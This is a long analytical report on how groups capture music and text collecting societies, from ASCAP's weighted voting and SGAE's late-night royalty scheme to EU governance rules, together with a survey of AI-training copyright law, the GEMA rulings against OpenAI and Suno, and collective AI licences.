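Competition law mostly protects the businesses that pay a collecting society. The writers and publishers it pays face a different danger, capture, in which one group runs the society for its own benefit at the other members' expense. Collecting societies are prone to capture because most members have little reason to monitor how they are run. A songwriter who receives €44 a year won't study the distribution plan, but a publisher that receives €400,000 has a strong reason to help write it.

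### Votes that follow the money

The U.S. government's 1941 complaint against ASCAP described a "self-perpetuating board of directors". The radio company iHeartMedia (2019) quotes the phrase in a submission to the Justice Department and says the board shut out many composers, leaving them no practical way to license their music. iHeartMedia pays ASCAP and wants it tightly regulated, but Time magazine also reported that ASCAP had refused a settlement that would have ended the board's power to perpetuate itself.

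Timberg, in *The Antitrust Aspects of Merchandising Modern Music*, explains how the directors stayed in place. They were hard to vote out because they served three-year terms and only a third of the seats came up at each annual election. Members also found it hard to leave, because they signed over all their future performing rights for 25 years and couldn't take back rights they had already assigned.

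Timberg had represented the government in framing ASCAP's 1950 consent decree. The decree made the whole board stand for election every year or two, and let members leave at the end of any year on three months' notice. It still allowed ASCAP to give more votes to members who earned more. Timberg thought this normal, since people who contribute more to a business usually have more say in it, but he saw that the top 15 or 20 writers could have elected every writer on the board. ASCAP's new rules therefore sorted writers into six income groups for nominations and board seats, and a quarter of all directorships went to concert music.

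In 1958 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives examined ASCAP's voting system. Writers had one vote for every $20 of revenue and publishers had one for every $500, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1958). Goodman (1960), in *Music Copyright Associations and the Antitrust Laws*, reports that around 1950 ASCAP paid writers $20 a year in the lowest class and $19,000 in the highest. At the 1958 rate, those payments would have given a writer in the lowest class one vote and a writer in the highest 950.

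Weighted voting is more dangerous in a collecting society than in an ordinary company. Shareholders buy their votes, so directors can't give their allies more of them by changing a formula. ASCAP's board set the formula for members' earnings, and votes for the board were weighted by those earnings. But equal votes are risky too, because thousands of members who earn almost nothing could vote themselves the income of the few whose songs attract customers.

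### Members who rate one another

ASCAP at first tried to pay members by counting performances, but counting cost so much that nothing was left for the composers. In 1921 it switched to ratings. Goodman describes how twelve songwriters rated themselves and their colleagues every quarter on popularity, prestige, merit, seniority and number of performances. Twelve publishers did the same for publishers, the largest of which received about $200,000 a year. A member who objected could appeal to a special board, and then to ASCAP's directors.

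Younger writers complained that older members who no longer wrote much were taking money that belonged to people whose songs were on the air. Members tried three times after 1938 to change the system but never won enough support.

The 1950 decree required ASCAP to base payments primarily on objective surveys of performances, and gave members a right of appeal to an independent arbiter. Writers filed 13 appeals in 1950, one in 1951, one in 1952 and none in 1953, which Timberg cited as a sign that the reform had worked. But members may have stopped appealing either because they were satisfied or because they thought it pointless. The House subcommittee found that the appeals board usually gave no basis for its decisions, that nobody wrote down how it interpreted the rules, and that members who won got relatively little. It also found no consistent relation between how often a member's works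 were played and the class in which ASCAP placed that member.

In 1960 the government and ASCAP agreed on a stronger remedy, which required ASCAP to submit certain changes in its distribution formula to the Justice Department or the court. Small publishers asked to take part in the proceedings to revise the decree, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Sam Fox Publishing Co., Inc. v. United States* (1961). Over the next forty years ASCAP made more than 30 changes, and the department almost never objected. In its 2000 memorandum, the department admitted that it had found no principled way to judge whether a change reflected what the music was worth to users. When members complained, ASCAP frequently cited the department's review as proof that its payments were fair.

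This is unusually good evidence about a remedy because the regulator itself reports that the remedy failed. A regulator can check whether a society followed its formula, but the relative value of a symphony and a jingle is a matter of taste and bargaining, and voting members settle it in their own favour unless something stops them.

### The night-time television scheme in Spain

The Spanish scheme known as La Rueda ("the wheel") used music that was actually broadcast. According to Legrand Network (2019), a music-business blog, some executives of the Spanish society SGAE and a handful of local publishers claimed royalties on music in late-night television programmes. An article on the journalism site torial says that broadcasters added background music to programmes few people watched, and that they owned the copyright in that music.

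Television channels pay SGAE a fixed sum, so extra music doesn't raise their bill. Suppose they pay €10 million a year, SGAE deducts nothing, and their programmes contain 80,000 minutes of music of equal weight. Each minute earns €125. If insiders add 20,000 minutes in the small hours, each minute earns €100. The insiders collect €2 million, and everyone else's income falls from €10 million to €8 million. A perfect log of what the channels played would not have prevented this, because they really did broadcast the extra music.

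In 2017 Spanish police raided SGAE's Madrid headquarters and arrested 18 people. Police had also searched the society in 2011, over an alleged diversion of its money, and arrested its then president, whom a court later acquitted.

The scheme became harder to correct because its opponents were losing their board seats. Complete Music Update, a trade news service, reports that in 2018 the Spanish representatives of the global publishers were locked out of an SGAE board meeting. The publishers began looking for other ways to license their catalogues in Spain, and their international confederation complained to CISAC in March 2018.

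### Publishers as members and competitors

Writers and publishers usually share control of a music society. Publishers bring expertise and most of the catalogue, but their interests can differ from the society's.

ASCAP's board has twelve writers and twelve publishers. In 2012, some publishers were trying to withdraw their digital rights from ASCAP while negotiating their own deals with Pandora. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of United States' Unopposed Motion* (2016) describes ASCAP as both the publishers' agent and their competitor, because it sells their rights but competes with them when they sell licences directly. A publisher on the board could therefore gain if ASCAP bargained badly. The department said this conflict led to the coordination that Judge Cote had found in the Pandora case.

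The department's investigation also found about 150 contracts that gave ASCAP exclusive rights, which its decree plainly forbade. Ordinary members sign a standard non-exclusive agreement. Members with valuable catalogues often negotiate separate contracts with terms such as advances, loans or guaranteed minimum payments, and from about 2008 ASCAP added exclusivity clauses to many of these contracts. ASCAP's board had to approve at least some of the advances and guarantees, and it never objected to the exclusivity clauses.

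ASCAP settled in May 2016 for $1.75 million, less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause* (2016) puts at more than $1 billion. The other terms probably mattered more. ASCAP removed publisher directors from all licensing decisions and agreed to annual training on the decree. It also had to send the department quarterly logs of any communications about breaches, according to Courthouse News' *Feds Nail Arts Licensing Group on Exclusive Deals* (2016).

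In a statement in MusicRow's *ASCAP Announces Settlement Agreement with U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), ASCAP said it never enforced the exclusivity clauses. The department answered that signing them broke the decree even if no one acted on them. ASCAP had also argued that it needed advances and guarantees to compete with BMI and other rivals for members. That may be true, and it complicates the department's 2000 forecast that competition for members would discipline ASCAP better than regulators had. Competition gave members with valuable songs better terms, but it gave the tens of thousands on the standard form no comparable bargaining power.

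Indian songwriters complained that music companies controlled the Indian Performing Right Society and kept too much of the money. In 2012 India's parliament required every copyright society to have equal numbers of authors and owners on its governing body, and forbade discrimination between them in paying royalties. The society registered under the new law in 2017, with the lyricist Javed Akhtar as chairman. Equal seats make it harder for companies to outvote writers, but writers can't tell from them whether the payments are right.

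VG WORT, the German society that collects for writers and publishers of texts, had generally paid publishers half of its income from statutory payments for uses such as private copying. Martin Vogel, an author of academic works, sued. In April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour, holding that a society acts as a trustee and may pay only those whose rights produced the income. German law gave publishers no such rights of their own, so they could receive a share only where authors had validly assigned their claims to them.

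VG WORT's rules provided for the publishers' share, but the court did not accept that a society could use its rules to give away authors' money. VG WORT then had to reclaim past payments from publishers. The German parliament restored much of what publishers had lost. Later in 2016 it allowed authors to agree, after a work appeared, to share the money, and in 2021 it gave publishers a statutory share again, with at least two-thirds going to authors unless the society decides otherwise.

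### Royalties that never reach an owner

A society can also enrich some members at the expense of others it fails to find. Every society collects money it can't match to an owner, and somebody must decide where it goes.

In the United States, a 2018 law set up the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which licenses streaming services to copy songs. In February 2021, twenty services gave the collective $424 million in royalties they had never matched to owners. The law requires the collective to look for those owners and to hold unclaimed money for at least three years. It can then divide what remains among the owners it has identified, in proportion to their market share. Large publishers have the biggest shares, and the law gives publishers ten of the fourteen voting seats on the board and songwriters four.

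The collective publishes its song database and lets owners search for their works, so this arrangement is not evidence of abuse. But the groups with the most votes would gain most from a poor search, and a songwriter who doesn't know they are owed money can't complain that someone else received it.

### Control by the state

Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry supervised STAGMA, Germany's Nazi-era monopoly, which took its instructions from outside its membership. The regime also expelled composers it classed as Jewish from the Reich Chamber of Music, which musicians had to join to work professionally.

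Goebbels, the minister, took an interest in the distribution formula too. Serious composers wanted to keep rules that favoured concert music over operetta and dance tunes. The composer Werner Egk recalled in his memoirs that in 1941 Goebbels shouted at Richard Strauss for having written that the minister had no say in how STAGMA divided its money. The story rests on Egk's memory, but the ministry did have power over STAGMA, which could operate only with the ministry's approval.

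In 1947 STAGMA took the name GEMA, which an earlier German society had used. Licensing bars and counting plays requires much the same staff and records under any government, which is partly why a society is useful to a state that wants to control musicians. Outside supervision can protect members only if the supervisor is subject to courts and elections.

### Assemblies, published accounts and the right to leave

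The EU's 2014 directive on collective management addresses most of these routes. Its governance rules give members votes, information and the right to leave.

| Route to capture | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Weighted votes | Every member may attend and vote at a yearly general assembly. Limits based on length of membership or money received must be fair and proportionate |
| Insiders on the board | A supervisory body must monitor managers, with fair and balanced representation of different kinds of member. Its members and the managers must declare conflicts of interest each year |
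| Biased distribution | The assembly decides the general distribution policy, and the society publishes an audited transparency report each year |
| Undistributed royalties | The society must normally pay owners within nine months of the end of the year in which it collected the money. After three years the assembly decides what to do with money it still can't distribute |
| Members who can't leave | An owner may withdraw rights on no more than six months' notice, though the society may make this take effect at the end of its financial year |

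The directive does not ban votes weighted by earnings, so members with higher incomes can still gain more control and use it to raise their incomes further, though to a lesser extent. It also relies heavily on the assembly, which works only if the members who attend are representative of the rest.

In June 2019, members of the Spanish collecting society SGAE voted against reforms that CISAC and the Spanish culture ministry had demanded (Cooke, 2019, *SGAE members vote against reforms demanded by CISAC and Spanish government*). When a society's rules have already given some members more money and influence, its assembly can vote to keep those rules, and the vote then makes them look legitimate.

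A society's accounts are useful only if it discloses them. Panorama Audiovisual (2020) reports that the ministry fined SGAE €100,000 for failing to provide information it was legally required to give. No Spanish society had repeatedly evaded such a request before, and others had sent the information once proceedings began.

Members' right to leave failed in a different way. Spain's competition regulator fined SGAE €2.95 million in 2019, partly for restricting members who wanted to withdraw some or all of their rights, according to Complete Music Update. The regulator had opened its investigation in 2017, after rival societies complained that SGAE made members hand over all their rights. A court later spared SGAE a penalty, but Spain's Supreme Court has annulled that ruling, according to *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE* (Santos, 2026). Songwriters have waited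 nine years since the investigation opened to learn whether a society may stop them from leaving.

Members also need another society they can join. Bird & Bird's *Spain CNMC sanctions abuse on the collective management of IP rights*, a law firm's note, reports the regulator's view that authors have little ability to change society, because the law reserves collective licensing for authorised bodies and few new ones enter the market. In the United States, ASCAP's near-monopoly left a dissatisfied writer with no real alternative in 1941, but by 2000 BMI was about as large. The Justice Department then proposed to replace its review of ASCAP's formula with a right to leave at the end of any year without losing money. ASCAP accepted on condition that BMI faced the same rule, because it did not want leaving ASCAP to be easier than leaving BMI.

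Being able to leave a society is useful to an owner whose songs another licensor wants, such as the publishers who account for most withdrawals in Europe, but almost useless to a writer who earns €44 a year. Small members may still benefit if a society improves its service for everyone to keep its large members from leaving. But it can also keep large members by paying them private advances, as ASCAP did.

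### Discipline from other societies

CISAC requires its members to follow professional rules on matters such as fair treatment of rights holders and distribution. Foreign societies have a strong reason to care whether a member complies, because a distorted distribution formula in Madrid also reduces what writers in Paris are paid.

CISAC investigated SGAE after the publishers' complaint and in April 2018 gave it a report recommending changes. In December, CISAC opened a sanction procedure because it saw too little progress. CISAC (2019) announced that its general assembly had voted on 30 May 2019 to expel SGAE for one year, citing complaints of discriminatory treatment and unfair distribution. Loudest's *SGAE given the boot by CISAC for a period of 1 year* gives the vote as 3,580 to 346, though it also wrongly attributes the Spanish regulator's fine to CISAC.

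SGAE's members rejected the reforms less than a month after CISAC expelled the society. The expulsion lasted almost two years. By the time CISAC readmitted SGAE in March 2021, the society had held new board elections, restored the representation of all groups of rights holders and adopted a code on conflicts of interest, according to Legrand Network (2021). It had also changed the weights it gave to different kinds of music, separated its music and audiovisual money, and introduced a 20 percent cap on royalties for music broadcast at night, in line with the law. It was also working on a project to deal with inaudible music in usage reports.

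These changes closely match CISAC's complaints, which suggests that the expulsion had some effect, but SGAE was under other pressure too. In the same period, the government fined it and blocked more than €2.5 million in royalty advances, and major publishers threatened to leave. The expulsion's direct effect was also limited, because it did not by itself end SGAE's reciprocal agreements, which foreign societies needed to collect their own writers' income from Spain. CISAC may have helped most by listing in detail what had to change, which gave the ministry, the publishers and SGAE's internal critics the same demands.

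WIPO's Good Practice Toolkit, published in 2018 and revised in 2021, offers a similar list for countries without a directive. It collects examples from national laws and societies' codes of conduct on subjects such as membership, governance, deductions and complaints, and suggests good practice for each. It is not binding and provides no sanctions, so it is most useful to a government drafting a law or a society that already wants to improve. Its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the laws and reforms that draw on it.

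### When a deduction is a member decision

Societies object when critics treat every departure from payment by use as favouritism. They argue that members may choose to spend part of their shared income on pensions, prizes or less popular music, and that such choices are a reason to have a society rather than a billing agency.

ASCAP's early history gives this argument some support. ASCAP promised that no successful writer, or anyone dependent on one, would "ever want". It paid for pensions, medical care, funerals, food and rent out of members' dues and part of its licence fees. Smoothing members' payments over time served a similar purpose. Oscar Hammerstein went eleven years without a Broadway hit between *Show Boat* and *Oklahoma!*, and Timberg reports that about 50 leading writers accepted a ceiling on their yearly payments in return for security.

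After 1950 ASCAP put 60 percent of writers' money into a fund that paid each writer according to average performances over five years. If nothing else changed, a writer with steady performances for five years and none in the sixth would still have received four-fifths of the usual payment from that fund, or 48 percent of the former total. A formula based only on current performances would have paid nothing. Writers who didn't know whose career would fade could sensibly vote for such a fund as insurance.

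The reply is much weaker when the people who lose money have no vote. VG WORT's authors had a legal claim to their money that the society's rules could not override. Foreign writers usually don't vote in the society that makes the deduction, so a German assembly that approves a pension fund is partly spending French songwriters' royalties. The directive forbids a society to deduct anything except management costs from money it collects for another society, unless that other society expressly agrees. A French songwriter who objects to GEMA's 10 percent deduction therefore has to persuade SACEM's members to stop consenting to it. The directive also requires a special report each year on how a society spends its social, cultural and educational deductions.

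## Where the law requires permission to train an AI model

As with cafés that play music, a collecting society can charge an AI developer only where training without a licence is unlawful, or risky enough that the developer would rather pay than face a lawsuit.

Suppose a collecting society is certain to sue a developer that trains without a licence. The developer expects to spend €5 million on lawyers and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing and owing €500 million, so a licence is worth up to €55 million to it. If new rulings cut that chance to 1 percent, the licence is worth up to €10 million. Real developers make some version of this calculation, so each judgment on AI training changes what a society can charge.

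### United States: fair use, one case at a time

American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that judges assess using four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, which serve a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

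Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI in June 2025. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the judge held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. But he wrote that training without permission will often be illegal, partly because a model can flood the market with competing books without copying any sentences from the originals.

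The third ruling went against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide whether a chatbot's developer needs a licence.

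For collecting societies, the most important open issue is whether lost licence fees count as harm under the fourth factor. Owners argue that unlicensed training harms them because they could have licensed it. Both California judges rejected this argument, and one called it circular because an owner loses a fee only if the law required one. But the trial judge in the ROSS case accepted that harm to a market for training data could count.

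An older case suggests that collecting societies can affect whether AI training requires permission. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use, partly because a collecting society, the Copyright Clearance Center, already sold licences for such copying. If judges apply that reasoning to AI, a society that sells some training licences would make unlicensed training harder to defend as fair use.

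### European Union: lawful unless the owner objects

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Digital Single Market Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Owners can opt out by reserving this right, which they must do in machine-readable form for material on the web. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of.

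Lawyers have argued about whether the general exception, which predates today's chatbots, covers generative AI. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, concluded in *Like Company v Google* that as a rule it does. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar's advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nobody had shown that Google trained on the publisher's articles. The court may therefore leave them unanswered. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also warned that some of his views on such questions were provisional.

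Szpunar's reading has limits, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises for software developers in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers can't use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs, including those in robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that automated visitors should leave alone. Szpunar thought even a sentence in a site's terms of use might count as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

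Under this rule, a society has little to sell to a developer with lawful access until the society's members opt out, and opting out is difficult. A songwriter can't edit the robots.txt file of a website that displays her lyrics. The Kluwer Copyright Blog reports that many crawlers ignore robots.txt, that no standard format exists, and that courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid opt-out. A common opt-out signal may help, since Cornelißen writes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect one.

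Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles to answer a question. He advised that a chatbot may infringe a press publisher's right if it evades a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Publishers can check such answers themselves, but they can't check training.

### Does the AI Act reach training abroad?

EU copyright law doesn't normally apply to copying outside the EU, so the EU's AI Act places a duty on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Under Article 53, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect copyright holders' opt-outs. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, adds that this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place.

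Supporters of a broad reading treat this as an ordinary product rule. The EU can require imported toys to meet its safety standards without regulating foreign factories. Critics reply that a preamble can't create a duty missing from the articles. They also argue that a developer who copies works only in Texas hasn't broken EU copyright law, so a policy of complying with that law wouldn't restrict that copying.

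The broad reading seems better, because many of the largest models come from outside the EU and the duty would otherwise have little effect on them. But the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on it. The Act gives owners no claim to royalties, and the European Commission enforces the duty, mainly through fines. A collecting society would still benefit indirectly, because a developer that had to honour European opt-outs everywhere would need a licence to use those works anywhere.

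### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's Article 30-4 allows copying for information analysis, including by companies, and owners have no general right to opt out. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that its main limit is an exclusion for uses that "unreasonably prejudice" the owner's interests. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. As in the Texaco case, offering a licence can strengthen an owner's position, but it is unclear how far this applies beyond such databases.

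British law is stricter, because its exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in London therefore needs permission to copy protected works. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training happened in Britain.

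Getty then argued that the model was itself an illegal copy, brought into Britain from abroad. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this, finding on expert evidence that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the training images. A British collecting society can demand payment from a developer that trains in London, but it therefore has no comparable claim against one that trains in Oregon and sells the model in London.

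The table sets out what each rule leaves a society to sell, as of December 2026.

| Place | Training without a licence | What a society can offer a developer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sometimes fair use, depending on the source, the outputs and market harm | Protection from lawsuits, and lawful copies |
| European Union | Probably lawful with lawful access, unless the owner opts out | Works whose owners have opted out |
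| Japan | Usually lawful, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Mostly convenience and better data |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful for commercial models trained there | Permission for training in Britain |

### GEMA v. OpenAI: when a model remembers a song

The British finding about weights matters because a model that contains a copy of a song could infringe copyright wherever someone stores it. GEMA has won two cases in Munich on that theory.

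The first case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), GEMA showed that ChatGPT could return complete lyrics, such as those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to very simple prompts.

Researchers call a model's ability to reproduce its training text memorisation. When a text appears many times in the training data, the probability that the model gives to each correct token can come close to 1. For a lyric of 300 tokens, the chance of producing the whole text is about one in 10⁹⁰ if the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, about 5 percent at 0.99, and 74 percent at 0.999. Software can recover the lyric from the model's weights even though the model holds no text file of it.

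In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that this was a copy and that the mining exception did not cover it, because a model that retains a work does more than analyse it. Thyagarajan reports that the judges held OpenAI responsible, not its users, since a simple prompt does not shift responsibility to the user. OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

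### GEMA v. Suno: six songs and 176 attempts

On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled on Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The case concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them.

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, a title and a style, and let the software generate the melody. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that they had to run the same prompt four times to get one of the songs they submitted to the court, 124 times for another, and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit.

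The judges concluded that the model had memorised the songs. They reasoned that the network always gives the same result for the same input and internal state, and that randomness comes from software that later selects among the possible sounds. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still lets a machine rebuild a recognisable song.

*AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), a critique by the law firm Freshfields, objects that the court appointed no independent technical expert, whereas the Getty case included an extensive expert hearing. It also doubts that a prompt containing the full lyrics is "simple", and notes that GEMA refused to file its other attempts.

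The 176 attempts are weaker evidence than the OpenAI lyrics, but they still count. A model picking each of 30 notes at random from a seven-note scale would match a given melody about once in 10²⁵ tries, so one exact match in 176 could not be luck. A chance resemblance is more likely than that calculation implies, because the songs GEMA produced were recognisable versions, some with altered notes, and the lyrics narrow down the rhythm. GEMA also chose which result to present. Memorisation is by far the most likely explanation for "Mambo No. 5", which took four attempts. For "Atemlos", the court would have had firmer evidence if it had seen all 176 results.

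The court separately refused the mining exception because it held that Suno lacked lawful access to the recordings. Suno had taken them from YouTube by getting around the "rolling cipher", a system that keeps changing the hidden address of each music file. This part of the ruling could stand even if a higher court rejects the theory of memorisation.

#### How a German court judged training in America

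Suno had trained its model in the United States, so GEMA's claim about the training rested on American copyright. German courts can normally judge a foreign company only for wrongs committed in Germany. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that the judges relied on section 131 of Germany's act on collecting societies, which lets a society bring all its claims against one infringer before one court. The rule concerns which German court hears a case, but the judges read it as also allowing German courts to hear claims about acts abroad.

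Freshfields argues that the legislature meant section 131 to apply more narrowly. Concert organisers used to travel from city to city without paying, and the section saved GEMA from having to sue in each one. The court pointed out that GEMA is based in Germany and that most of the songwriters are German, but Freshfields replies that neither fact usually gives a court power over acts abroad. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Throwing comity to the wind* (2026) criticises the ruling for disregarding comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' legal systems. The critics have a good case, because the connection between the American training and Germany was weak. They have less reason to object to the court's use of American law, which follows from the territorial nature of copyright.

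Before the judgment, commentators writing in *Muscles from Munich?* thought the court might order expert evidence on American law. Instead, the judges analysed fair use themselves in 31 pages, and found that no factor helped Suno:

- **Purpose.** The model generated copies of the songs, so the use was not transformative.
- **Nature of the works.** The songs were highly creative.
- **Amount.** Suno had used complete recordings.
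- **Market.** The outputs could replace the originals in the market for light music.

They distinguished the Anthropic and Meta rulings because neither case involved outputs that reproduced the books, which is a fair reading of both. Their evidence on the market was much thinner. They noted that Suno's service had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, and thought the effect would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a similar song. But GEMA measured that rate with prompts containing the original lyrics, and most visitors presumably typed something else.

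The court ordered Suno to stop training on the songs in the United States, storing them in the model in Germany, offering that model there, and distributing versions of the songs. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno can appeal, and even if it loses, an American court need not enforce a German order about copying in the United States.

If the ruling survives, German collecting societies will have a legal advantage that their members lack. Freshfields stresses that only societies can use section 131, so a songwriter suing alone could not bring the American claim to Munich. GEMA also needed its members' authority. PPC Land reports that between September 2024 and October 2025, composers and publishers signed supplementary agreements covering AI.

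Proving memorisation still takes a lot of work. The court needed well over a hundred pages for six songs, and GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers, can't test every song this way. A developer could also add filters that block recognisable outputs, which would make memorisation harder to prove without removing it. But a few proven cases may be enough to persuade developers to negotiate, because a developer that has lost a case about six songs can't be sure which others its model has memorised.

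### Reforms under debate

The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026 would make infringement easier to prove. It encouraged voluntary collective licences and urged the Commission to propose full transparency about training. A developer that failed to meet that duty would be presumed to have infringed unless it proved otherwise. The resolution also asked that the EU's intellectual property office manage opt-outs. Parliament can't turn such a resolution into law by itself, but Schlinger (2026) reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* that on 20 November 2026 Germany and 14 other member states asked the Commission to propose legislation as soon as possible.

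A presumption of infringement would strengthen collecting societies' bargaining position without changing what developers may copy. It would burden any developer that cannot document its sources, including small ones. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, counts such a presumption among the major barriers to data access that the current opt-out system avoids.

Some scholars have proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. The Kluwer post tests the idea against the Berne Convention's three-step test, under which an exception must cover only certain special cases and must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. It concludes that a licence narrow enough to pass would give developers too little certainty, and that a broader one would probably fail. It also cites the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, who warns that charging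 developers before they have a product puts the cost at the wrong stage.

Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, reports that the German government's proposal of November 2026 would charge generative AI services when they produce content that competes with human work, rather than when they train their models. Collecting societies would pass the money to owners who let developers train on their works for free. Owners who opted out would get nothing from this fund, but could sell their own licences.

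Because the payment would depend on what a service produces, nobody would have to prove memorisation or find out where the training took place. But someone would have to decide which outputs compete with human work, which is difficult when the same chatbot writes love songs and tax letters. Letting owners opt out could also weaken the societies. Warner Music has already made a deal with Suno, and Universal Music with Suno's rival Udio. If owners who could make such deals opted out, the fund would mainly represent those with less to sell, much as large publishers left gaps in the societies' online music catalogues when they withdrew.

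### Will training move to permissive countries?

Biga argues that countries with restrictive rules give up the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, lists the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel as more permissive competitors. A company can easily train a model outside the country where it is based, as Stability AI did when it was based in London and trained its model abroad. Copyright may not have driven that choice, because cheap computing power is reason enough to train in America.

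Moving the computers abroad avoids only the rules on copying during training. Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* makes the opposing argument that European copyright becomes relevant once companies sell their models in Europe. Suno stored its model on servers in Germany to serve German users, and the Munich court treated each stored model as a copy made in Germany. Even if a developer kept the weights on American servers, the model's outputs would still reach German listeners.

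The market-access argument is right in principle, but current law only partly supports it. Claims over stored models depend on proving memorisation, and the British and German courts disagree about whether models contain copies at all. The AI Act's obligations don't depend on that question, but the Act's reach is disputed and copyright owners can't use it to collect money. A payment on outputs would be the surest way to charge for models trained elsewhere, but it is still a proposal.

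A country's leverage also depends on the size of its market. Few developers would leave the whole EU to avoid a moderate fee, but a developer might well withhold a service from a small country that charged a fee on its own. Even the German government warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to obtain in Europe.

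## Collective licences for AI training now on offer

Several collecting societies already sell AI licences, although the courts have not settled when developers need one. The licences differ mainly in whether they permit training, fine-tuning, retrieval or workplace prompts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, such as medical journals. In retrieval, software looks up documents in response to a question and passes them to the model to use in its answer. With a workplace prompt, an employee supplies the text, for example by pasting an article into a chatbot and asking for a summary.

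AI developers need a licence for training, while employers need one for prompts used at work. Collecting societies have sold copying licences to employers for decades.

### Licences for a company's own AI tools

In mid-2024 the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), which licenses text in the United States, added AI rights to an annual licence it already sold to companies for copying articles. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) calls this the first collective licence for using works in a company's internal AI systems. According to WIPO (2025), customers may summarise the works, mine them and train AI applications on them, as long as the use stays inside the company.

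In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licenses copying from books, magazines and journals. Its members are Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and, for writers, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). Since 1 May 2025, CLA's business licence has let staff use works from participating publishers as prompts, but only in AI tools that do not train on them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. Staff at a British drug company can therefore ask a chatbot to summarise a journal article, while an American company with CCC's licence can also train an in-house model on it. PLS is asking publishers whether to offer similar rights, again without training, to schools and universities, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026).

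Australia has followed the same order. Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* (2026) describes a May 2025 extension of its business licence that lets staff put news articles into prompts, with journal articles and other works due in mid-2026. In May 2026 the society was still consulting its members about licences for retrieval and for developing models. A change in the law may affect those plans. In October, Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) urged ministers not to allow developers to train on works simply because their owners have not opted out.

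Permissions to use copyrighted works in prompts were easy to sell because customers already had a contract with the society and a reason to worry about claims from publishers. But the payments come from law firms and drug companies, not from the chatbot's developer.

### Text for training

CLA's Generative AI Training Licence lets developers use text, but not other media, for training, fine-tuning and retrieval. PLS represents over 4,500 publishers and ALCS over 125,000 writers, but the licence is voluntary, so its repertoire is smaller than those figures suggest. CLA had planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025, but publishers began opting in only in March 2026, according to *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026). Publishers that don't belong to PLS can also join. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* describes tailored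 terms and an indemnity against infringement claims, but lists no price or licensees.

PLS also plans an online store where AI companies could get copies of the works. The store could matter as much as the licence, because a developer that is confident of winning in court may still pay for clean, complete files.

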